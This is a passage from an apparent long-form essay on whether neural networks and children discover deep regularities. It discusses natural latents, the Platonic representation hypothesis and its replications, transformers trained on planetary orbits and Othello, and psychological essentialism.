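Saxe and colleagues also found that the data determine the network's internal representation only up to a rotation. Two trained networks can therefore have the same categories even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. Both networks place the same items close together, and later research on agreement between models measures this similarity.

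### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds in the same environment will tend to form the same concepts, because the environment largely determines which summaries of it are useful. If so, a learner would arrive at categories similar to ours without being given them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) provides a mathematical basis for part of this idea.

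They consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable, or latent, Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
2. Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of the gas. We can measure it in either region, and once we know it, the positions and speeds of molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

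The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches. Whether most flips were heads is nearly redundant, because both batches usually give the same answer. The bias must therefore nearly determine that answer. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, if every bias is equally likely beforehand, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain on average.

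Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must determine it, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, so X₁ must determine Alice's. The same argument applies to X₂, and together these two requirements are the redundancy condition. The theorems hold approximately when the conditions do.

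This result is stronger than the earlier impossibility theorems might lead us to expect, and it requires no list of animals or gases. But natural latents do not always exist, and the agents must already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, a choice that matters a great deal, as the cow pictures show.

Let X₁ be the left half of a photograph and X₂ the right half, each showing part of the animal and part of the ground. We can tell both the species and the type of ground from either half, so any natural latent must determine both. The theorem does not separate them into two variables, and if every cow stands on grass, they are effectively a single variable. Now let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of the same animal in fields chosen independently. The ground in one gives no information about the ground in the other, so a natural latent can contain information about the animal but not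 about the field. The choice of X₁ and X₂ therefore determines which features are picked out, as the pairs of views do in von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell usually mean parts that are separate in space or time, and an agent with a body may get many such divisions without effort. This makes the hypothesis more plausible for robots and animals than for a program given shuffled photographs. But a concept shared by two agents may still not be deep, because their agreement covers only the distribution they both predict.

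### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Much of the evidence for shared concepts comes from comparing trained networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and larger models supposedly form better representations of what casts them.

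The researchers compared an image model with a language model using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model represents most similarly, and the ten whose captions the language model represents most similarly. A picture's score is the fraction of the ten that appear in both groups, so three shared pictures give 0.3. The alignment score is the average over all the pictures. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, and models whose groups always match would score 1.

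Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with image models, but their alignment scores reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. They also compared 78 image models with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They suggested three reasons: fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger models are better able to reach the best representation, and networks tend to find simple solutions.

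Their mathematical argument assumes an idealised world of separate events, in which every kind of sensor records each event without losing information. For two observations a and b, certain learners then arrive at a similarity of log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))], apart from a constant. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the observations occur close together than by chance. Since every sensor records the same events, the similarities are the same for pictures and words.

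Even if this argument applied to real sensors, it would not separate deep regularities from superficial ones. If cows and meadows occur together 1.8 times as often as chance would predict, the ideal representation gives them a similarity of log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. This representation accurately models a world in which cows are usually in meadows, but it contains no information about what would happen if someone moved the cows. Huh and colleagues accept a similar consequence for social bias, as they expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately rather than remove them.

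*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the statistical structure of reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. This seems to me mainly an objection to the wording, since a representation can encode that structure more and more accurately.

### Do models really converge?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. First, some measures of similarity give positive scores by chance when representations are wide, meaning that they use many numbers per picture. Second, researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they have more chances of a high score by luck.

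Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and recalculating the whole score each time, which shows how high it can be when captions are matched at random. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. The models increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

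*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether image and language models agree in detail even on nearest neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest match for a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, an image model can find a car in the same pose, but a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of two image models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

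The score was stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved alignment only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole difference. They also found that the most capable recent language models no longer aligned better with image models, at least when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

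A replication from November 2026 partly restores the original trend. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models with several sets of captions. The correlation between a model's score on a test of general knowledge and its alignment with an image model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, which suggests that the Wikipedia captions were too noisy rather than too short. Skill in mathematics did not correlate significantly with alignment.

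With the better captions, alignment between image and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result concerns broad categories, where Koepke and colleagues had found agreement too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that four studies of convergence used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. So far there is good evidence that models share broad categories, but not that they converge on a single detailed representation.

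### From agreement to reality

Even if the models agree, a superficial feature could be the cause. If every cow in a collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, an image model that uses only the ground and a language model that uses only the words "cow" and "camel" will divide it in the same way. Their alignment score could be high even though the image model has no concept of a cow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly warns that, without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, the hypothesis may lead us to mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation.

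Models also have more in common than the world they learn about. Many learn from overlapping collections of web pages, with similar architectures and training objectives. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that available hardware favours some designs over others. The training procedure can also make models alike. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes a class of simple networks in which most of the best solutions do not match one another, but the ones that the usual step-by-step training favours do match, up to a rotation.

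Adversarial examples show that models can share features that nobody would call deep. An image altered to mislead one network often misleads others trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues attributed this to non-robust features that the networks share. They trained several architectures on the apparently mislabelled pictures they had made with a single network. The first network's adversarial examples most often misled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

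Agreement between networks is stronger evidence that a shared feature is essential when they would be less likely to agree on a superficial one. As with Buckner's test of agreement across methods, ten networks trained on photographs from one country may all rely on the ground, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. It would be much better evidence if they were trained on photographs from ten countries, where the ground is related to the animals in different ways, and still relied on the same feature.

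Images and text seem to be more independent than two sets of photographs, so agreement between them is interesting. Huh and colleagues' most striking example is colour. They worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and separately from language models trained on text. Both sets of similarities roughly matched how people perceive colours.

However, the people who wrote the text see with human eyes, and cameras record colour in three channels designed to suit those eyes. A bird with a fourth type of colour receptor would arrange some colours differently. The agreement is good evidence that a model can recover the structure of human colour perception from text alone, but weaker evidence that this structure belongs to the things we see.

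## Does a network that predicts orbits find the law of gravitation?

Planetary orbits are a better test than pictures of cows of whether a network has found a deep regularity. Physicists know the law behind the orbits, but nobody can state exactly what makes a picture a picture of a cow. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned Kepler's account, Newton's or neither.

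Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained to predict the next position. Its 20 billion training tokens recorded where the Sun and planets were at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

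The researchers calculated the orbits from Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on one another. Every simulated planet therefore follows an exact ellipse, and all the positions are consistent with Kepler's account.

### What carries over to a new task

The no-free-lunch theorem says that a learner that does well on some rules must do badly on others. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a test they call an inductive bias probe to see which rules a trained network prefers when it has few examples. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) explains one of their simpler cases with a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". The state is the pad the frog is on. If it starts on pad 1, the calls "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both leave it on pad 2.

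The probe has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the frog's next call.
2. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of calls with the label of the final pad.
3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other sequences.
4. Return to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A network that generalises by pad will give the two sequences above the same label every time. The first measure, R-IB, is how often the network's predictions agree for two inputs in the same state. The second, D-IB, is 1 minus how often they agree for two inputs in different states. Both are needed because a network that always outputs 1 gets a perfect score on the first but fails the second. Different pads get the same random label half the time, so the researchers rescaled the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. With five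 pads, a transformer that always predicted a permitted call scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For orbits, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on linear functions of this state and compared it with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often produced similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

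Vafa and colleagues see it as an advantage that the probe depends only on which inputs share a state, not on how a network encodes the state. That holds for the lily pads, but with orbits the result also depends on which functions of the state count as simple. If we know the star's mass, we can calculate a planet's ellipse and its place on it from its position and velocity, and vice versa. A network that stores the ellipse and place therefore has the same information as one that stores position and velocity, but a linear function of velocity is a complicated function of the variables it stores, much as "green" is complicated for someone who grew up with "grue". The poor score shows that the network does not readily generalise in Newton's terms, though it may still have equivalent knowledge in other terms.

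### Five laws of gravity

The researchers then tested directly whether the transformer could predict the force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the force at 1% of the positions, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, even though the force always points toward the Sun. The transformer didn't need to know the planets' masses, because the researchers had scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1.

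In a larger test, the transformer learned to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. The researchers applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions, and the search returned a different formula for each. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The oracle in this test averaged the forces in the two most similar states it had seen, without using a formula, yet the same search recovered m₁m₂/r² from its predictions every time.

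The comparison is not quite fair, because the oracle received the masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer could not work it out from the positions. To make up for this, the researchers gave the transformer two known forces from each test orbit. Anyone who knows the inverse-square law needs only one, since a force of 4 at distance 1 implies a force of 1 at distance 2. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and got the formula m₁/eʳ rather than an inverse-square law, so missing information cannot fully explain the failure.

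The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network had five laws, because all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions follow no short formula, the search will fit the quirks of each sample.

Three language models from 2025, which had certainly been trained on text about Newton, also did badly when Vafa and colleagues gave them 10 of 450 force values without saying what the numbers were. More recent systems can do better when they investigate for themselves. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) puts language-model agents in simulated universes with altered laws. In one two-dimensional universe, an agent worked out that gravity weakens as 1/r, but missed a uniform force pushing everything north. The agent justified the 1/r law by the way field lines spread in two dimensions, which is textbook physics it didn't have to find in the data.

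### Enough of the board

The board game Othello provides a similar test. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. A network that learns from lists of moves never sees the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) frames the question as whether such a network exploits superficial statistics or keeps track of the board.

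Several studies support the second answer. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work found that a transformer first updates an internal representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

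Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the inductive bias probe. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the reconstructed board still had the correct set of legal moves. The transformer was also better at separating boards with different legal moves (0.63) than at separating different boards with the same legal moves (0.46).

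These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, since a network can represent the board without relying on it in a new task. The transformer also retained much more than a list of moves. Othello training raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when the new task was to identify which colour had more discs.

### Three changes to the network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies three missing biases as the reason the orbit transformer had not found the force.

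The first is spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 of the Earth's distance from the Sun. A network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that in the trained network, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space can hardly calculate 1/r². More data helps, but in small experiments with simple waves, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

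This made long predictions unstable. To predict a long orbit, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct errors. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best network that used bins.

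It still did not represent the force accurately. The third change was to shorten its memory. In Newton's physics, forces determine acceleration, so the next position depends on the present position and velocity, and two successive positions are enough to estimate both. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the position and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star.

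The researchers compared networks that could use the last 2 positions with networks that could use the last 100. They examined both kinds with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, with weights chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible.

| | Memory of 2 positions | Memory of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
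| R² for the size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in predicting orbits | larger | smaller |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 100 times as much variation unexplained as an R² of 0.999 (10% against 0.1%). At intermediate memory lengths, the networks shifted steadily from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short memory produces a Newtonian model, which calculates forces, while a long memory produces a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse to the orbit and continues it.

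The Keplerian network predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its resistance to noise. A long memory can help with this. Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 and each recorded position is off by about 0.1. An estimate of its velocity from two positions 0.2 time units apart will then be off by about 0.7. With a hundred positions, most of the noise can cancel. An engineer would normally choose between these networks by their accuracy on new orbits, and would therefore choose the one that represents the force less well.

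### What a linear probe can establish

We can rearrange the equation above to get a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)]/Δt². A probe could therefore obtain the force by combining the network's prediction with its two inputs, even if the network never calculated a force as a separate step. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, the approximation gives 99.7% of the true value. A network with two inputs and accurate predictions was therefore always likely to pass part of this test. The approximation is worse close to the star, and it does not explain how a linear probe could read the strength of the force as well as its components.

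A probe can also read a quantity that the network doesn't use. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained networks to predict the next state of various physical systems and found that probes could read the energy from the networks. When they replaced the internal value that encoded the energy with the value from another example, the predictions hardly changed. For a body moving under an inverse-square force, the probe's R² was 0.80, but the correlation between the substituted energy and the change in the prediction was −0.02.

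This matters for the Keplerian network because an orbit's energy depends only on the star's mass and the length of the ellipse. The star's mass was the same in all of Liu and colleagues' data, so reading the length of the ellipse amounts to reading the energy. Liao and Cao's networks received the full state and did not need the energy, but a network that continues an ellipse would need its length. Substituting the length from another orbit would show whether the Keplerian network works that way.

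The philosopher Claus Beisbart also argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that a network contains an explanation only if it uses the explanatory variable in its predictions. He adds that only human interpretation turns such a variable into a force. This seems less of an obstacle, because a network that responded correctly to every change in the masses and distances would have found the regularity no matter what anyone called its variables.

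A more serious limit is that a probe can detect only what the researcher tests for. Liu and colleagues tested for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already described them, and they acknowledge that probing requires this prior knowledge. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation because the researcher has to specify the states. Neither method would reveal an unfamiliar law in a network trained on data that nobody understands.

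### Is the ellipse accidental?

The ellipse is a true regularity, not a coincidence like the meadow behind the cow. It holds for any planet bound to a single star, whatever the planet's mass or the size of its orbit, and it follows from Newton's law whenever only two bodies matter. When a third body pulls strongly or a spacecraft fires its engine, the ellipse fails but Newton's law still holds. Newton's law covers every case the ellipse does and many more, so it is the deeper regularity for every user.

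Vafa drew much the same distinction when he told MIT that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on the one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new ones. Newton's law is itself slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's theory predicts accurately. We can therefore rank the three by depth without claiming that any of them is final.

A collision would help distinguish the two kinds of network. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1 at speed 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1, and a collision raises its speed to 1.2. Its new orbit is an ellipse that reaches a distance of about 2.6. Two positions after the collision are enough to calculate the new path, and the ellipse is within the range of Liu and colleagues' training data, so the short-memory network should predict it at once. The long-memory network would still have 98 positions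 from the old circle along with the two from the ellipse, and its predictions would probably be wrong until the old positions had dropped out of its memory.

If the star's mass doubled instead, both networks would fail. The short-memory network has learned how one star pulls at each distance, but it has no variable for the star's mass. Calling it Newtonian therefore overstates what it has learned, because the law of gravitation also specifies how the force depends on the masses.

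Liu's blog post on the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues that a world model need not contain Newton's laws, since people can predict the flight of a ball without them. If the only task is to continue ellipses, several models will do equally well. Liu suggests that more varied tasks would favour models that use Newton's laws. Chaotic systems, for example, have no simple curve to continue. This is plausible, and it agrees with the evidence that changes of setting help a learner separate deep regularities from shallower ones.

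### What the researchers supplied

Liu and colleagues call their biases simple and general. Smooth coordinates and tolerance of noise would suit almost any task involving motion. The short memory is harder to classify. The idea that the future depends only on the recent past applies equally to gravity, pendulums, springs and forces that weaken with the cube of distance. But the choice of two positions comes from Newton's second law. If forces determined velocity, as they nearly do for a bead sinking in honey, one position would be enough.

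Two positions were also enough only because the simulated star always had the same mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varies, so a network would need at least a third position to estimate how strongly the star pulls. Locality is a general bias, but Liu and colleagues used their knowledge of the answer to set its strength. A learner could try several memory lengths itself, but if it chose by accuracy on ordinary orbits, it would choose a long one. To choose the short one, it would need data on collisions or other changes, or a preference for simplicity that happened to favour forces.

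Other successful methods were given more help. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of data on the real Sun, planets and large moons. Their network calculated an interaction between each pair of bodies, made it equal and opposite for the two, added up the interactions on each body and divided by a learned number, which served as the body's mass. This design builds in Newton's second and third laws. Symbolic regression then recovered the inverse-square law, and the masses were also correct.

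Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", though he considers it a significant achievement. The phrase is a little harsh, because the design would have suited an inverse-cube force equally well. The researchers supplied a background ontology of forces and masses, and the network found the particular law. Lemos and colleagues say that no one can discover a theory without imposing some constraints.

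*NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) leaves the form of the law more open. It fitted formulas to the motion of 246 asteroids, used 31 more to choose between them and tested the result on another 31. The chosen formula was the inverse-square law. But the method searches for formulas and uses accelerations towards and away from the Sun, a variable that already suits a central force.

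A generic transformer is harder to convert. Christou, Kar and colleagues (*Where Structure Enters a World Model*, 2026) trained transformers on orbits, using models about the same size as Vafa and colleagues', and had some of them also estimate the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this extra task reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. But in two of the five runs, it did no better than a similar task using a quantity that is not constant, so the benefit may not come entirely from conservation.

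They also repeated the force test with a small number of labelled forces. Their best combination of changes measured positions relative to the star and trained the network on how its internal state changes over time. This raised the average cosine between the predicted and true directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0.54 is equivalent to a constant error of about 57 degrees. The result comes from a single pretraining run, but it suggests that a transformer with partial knowledge of physics does not automatically learn the rest.

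*Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) warns that building physical assumptions into a model too rigidly can suppress the effect that researchers hope to find. The network of Lemos and colleagues, for instance, makes every force between two bodies equal and opposite. If some pair of bodies broke that rule, the network would have to fit their motion in some other way, perhaps by getting a mass wrong.

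## Where does the background structure come from, in people and in models?

Lemos and colleagues could build forces and masses into their network because they had studied physics. People who train image classifiers usually supply structure less deliberately, through the labels they choose.

Šekrst and Skansi use this point against an argument for essences. According to that argument, if a machine working only from data arrives at the same categories as we do, the categories seem to be in the data, and so in the world. Šekrst and Skansi reply that in supervised learning the machine never works only from data, because it learns from labelled examples. If the people who labelled pictures "cat" or "dog" had sorted them into "pet" and "stray" instead, the algorithm would have learned that division, as far as the pictures allowed. The features it uses don't have to be essential either. For example,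 one system recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs.

This seems right, but labels are not completely arbitrary. If someone labelled photographs by tossing a coin, we could not expect any classifier to get more than half of the new ones right. Good results on new photographs are therefore evidence of a real regularity connecting photographs with labels, though it may be something as superficial as a watermark.

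Mattioli adds that labelling is never neutral, because every set of labels presupposes one of several possible ways of dividing up the world. Systems that recognise emotions, for example, assign faces to a few categories such as fear and happiness, on the assumption that each emotion has one expression in every culture and situation. If annotators labelled the test faces using the same assumption, a high score would not support it. The two positions are compatible, since labels can presuppose an ontology without providing evidence for it.

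### Features or relations?

Satosi Watanabe, who proved the ugly duckling theorem, wrote in 1985 that all pattern recognition tacitly takes an Aristotelian view. On this view, the world consists of separate objects with both fleeting accidental properties and lasting ones, and some of the lasting ones, the "features", determine an object's class. In *Similarity-Based Pattern Analysis and Recognition*, the computer scientist Pelillo (2013) calls this an "essentialist paradigm". He argues that it led researchers to describe each object by a list of numbers and to neglect its relations to other objects. In his account, physicists, biologists and psychologists had already found essences an obstacle. Experiments in the 1970s, for instance, suggested that everyday categories have typical and less typical members instead of a defining set of properties. In his lecture *Through the Philosopher's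 Glass*, Pelillo (2017) also quotes William James, who held that a property essential to a thing on one occasion may be inessential on another.

"Essentialist" describes engineers' hopes for their networks better than it describes the networks' behavior. A network that relies on a watermark to recognize horses is using a lasting property of the photograph, but the watermark is hardly part of the essence of a horse.

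Pelillo's alternative is to derive classes from the similarities between objects. This suits proteins, which are hard to describe by a list of attributes but which biologists can compare by lining up their sequences. It also creates a mathematical difficulty, because similarities may not fit ordinary geometry. If we judge a centaur to be at distance 1 from a man and 1 from a horse, any map that keeps those distances must put the man and the horse at most 2 apart, even if we judge them to be 5 apart. Pelillo acknowledged in 2013 that such methods were still too scattered to seriously challenge the traditional approach.

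Relational approaches also need prior structure. Adding a letter to the sequence CAT gives CART, and replacing one gives CUT. If an addition counts as a distance of 1 and a replacement as 2, CAT is closer to CART, but if we swap the two values, it is closer to CUT. The relational approach thus replaces the choice of features with a choice of similarity measure, as the ugly duckling theorem would lead us to expect.

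### Learning without class labels

Many current models are self-supervised, meaning that they learn from unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of it, such as the next word of a text. Šekrst and Skansi argue that people still bring in their own categories when they interpret the groups that a program finds in such data. This is a weaker argument, because naming a group does not create it. A program that sorts stars into two groups by brightness and colour has already separated them before an astronomer calls one group "giants". The astronomer contributed earlier, by measuring brightness and colour.

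For language models, the original argument needs only a small change. Whenever someone writes "cow", they classify something, so a large collection of text contains billions of labels. It also contains opinions about which regularities are deep. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) describes how generic sentences such as "Birds lay eggs" express these opinions. They refer to a whole kind, present the property as lasting and non-accidental, and allow for exceptions, such as male birds. People often write that cows eat grass or have hooves, but seldom that cows have green backgrounds.

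A language model could therefore learn from text that a cow's shape is a better guide to identifying it than the meadow around it, even if every cow in every photograph stood on grass. This is a great advantage over learning from pictures alone. But the text contains this distinction because people had already drawn it, and they do not always draw it well. For example, "Girls wear pink" has the same grammar as "Birds lay eggs", although the first describes a social convention and the second a biological trait.

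The argument is weakest for data such as planetary positions, which contain no human categories. But the orbit transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on such data did not readily generalise in terms of forces, so the absence of human categories is not enough to make a learner find deeper ones.

### The kangaroo among the goats

People seem to expect deep structure from an early age. Psychological essentialism is the belief that certain categories, such as tigers or gold, have a hidden reality, or essence, that makes their members what they are. People can hold this belief whether or not essences exist, and without any idea of what a tiger's essence is.

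Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, tested this belief with stories about baby animals. In one, a newborn kangaroo, pictured hairless and curled up, grew up among goats. The researchers asked whether it would be good at hopping or at climbing, and whether it would have a pouch. The 25 children who heard the stories, aged four to five and a half, mostly said the animal would have the traits of the species it was born to. They did so 67% of the time for physical features, where guessing would give 50%, and more often for behaviour.

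The children might have just associated the word "kangaroo" with hopping and pouches. To check, the researchers asked 12 other children, aged about four, what the animals were like as newborns. These children attributed the physical features to newborns only 40% of the time, so the children in the first study do seem to have expected those features to develop. But they attributed the behaviours to newborns 87% of the time, so the pouch is better evidence than the hopping, which is the part of the result that people usually repeat.

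Other experiments that Gelman reviews support the same conclusion. By the age of four or five, children say that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus is still a porcupine. They also expect a blackbird to share a newly learned property with a flamingo, which they have heard called a bird, rather than with a bat that looks more like the blackbird. Studies have found such beliefs about animals in many societies, but beliefs about social groups vary much more. In one comparison, children's essentialism about race increased with age in the United States and decreased in Israel.

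In most of these tasks, an adult tells the child what kind of thing each item is. When young children have to sort things themselves, they usually go by appearance, especially shape. But a label can change what they infer. Two-year-olds who hear a pterodactyl called a "dinosaur" conclude that it doesn't live in a nest, although it looks like a bird. Children, like classifiers, depend on someone else to point out many of the categories that matter.

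The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that hearing the same word for two things makes them seem more alike. They taught children two invented categories, "ziblet" and "flurp", which differed in the ratio of buttons to fingers. When tested without the names, the children generalised mainly by overall similarity. Gelman replies that the ratio rule was unusually difficult, and that children do generalise by category when the categories are clearer. Children probably use both similarity and beliefs about kinds, as she concludes, so the experiments do not show that they disregard appearances.

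### A useful bias that also misleads

The reasoning that works for kangaroos fails for languages. Young children who speak one language tend to think that a baby will grow up speaking its birth parents' language, whoever raises it. Gelman describes a study of five- and six-year-olds in which those who had learned a second language after age three made this mistake less often. Surprisingly, they were also less likely to say that an animal's birth determines its sounds and physical traits. About half of them consistently said that the adoptive parents determine these. The children had apparently extended a lesson about language to animals, where it is wrong.

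Culture also influences what children think an essence is. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* describes an experiment about a calf raised by a pig. Children at first said it would grow up to be a cow. After hearing that a doctor had replaced the calf's blood with the pig's, they more often said it would be a pig, while adults still said a cow. The children may have taken literally what adults say about family and shared blood.

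Even successful predictions about animals do not show that species have the essences people imagine. Biologists identify species as interbreeding populations, whose members do not share a set of identical inner properties. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2018) note that essentialism helps people generalise from few examples, but that applying it too rigidly makes evolution harder to understand. Someone who thinks every tiger has the same unchanging nature will struggle to see how tigers could have descended from something else. Animals of one kind have much in common, so the bias is useful even to a four-year-old who does not know why they are alike.

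Psychologists disagree about where the bias comes from. Some attribute it to an innate system for reasoning about living things, which people later extend to social groups. Gelman (2003), in *Why do we essentialize*, thinks it results from more general skills: distinguishing appearance from reality, looking for causes, noticing which properties go together and understanding how labels work. If she is right, children can come to believe in essences without starting with a theory of animals.

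### Objects before words

Babies seem to understand something about objects before they can understand labels. Elizabeth Spelke, Susan Carey and other psychologists attribute this to core knowledge, a small set of innate, very general concepts such as object, agent, cause and number. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-old babies a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either one long rod or two short ones. The babies looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had expected a single object. Babies who had seen the rod at rest showed no such preference.

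Shared motion would also separate a cow from its meadow, even for a viewer who knew nothing about cows. A still photograph doesn't contain this cue, so an image classifier has a harder task than the baby did.

Critics doubt that the knowledge is innate. When other researchers repeated the test with newborns, the babies looked longer at the single long rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces before. A four-month-old has been awake for roughly a thousand hours, which may be enough time to learn that things that move together are usually connected. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland argue that general learning mechanisms can discover the specialised principles that young children seem to follow. The newborns' behaviour is evidence against a fully formed concept of an object at birth, but not against an innate readiness to acquire one quickly from motion.

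### Quine's answer to Goodman

W. V. Quine used evolution to explain why people expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue. In his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), he argued that every learner needs an innate sense of which things are similar, since otherwise no experience would count as a repetition of an earlier one. Creatures whose sense of similarity regularly led them to false expectations tended to die before reproducing. We have therefore inherited a sense of similarity that fits the world fairly well.

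This explains how a learner can start with a suitable bias that nobody designed. But natural selection favours biases that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, and these need not track the deepest regularities. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are nearly always insects, but a frog will also snap at a pellet an experimenter moves past it. Its rule relies on a superficial statistic of the surroundings in which its ancestors evolved.

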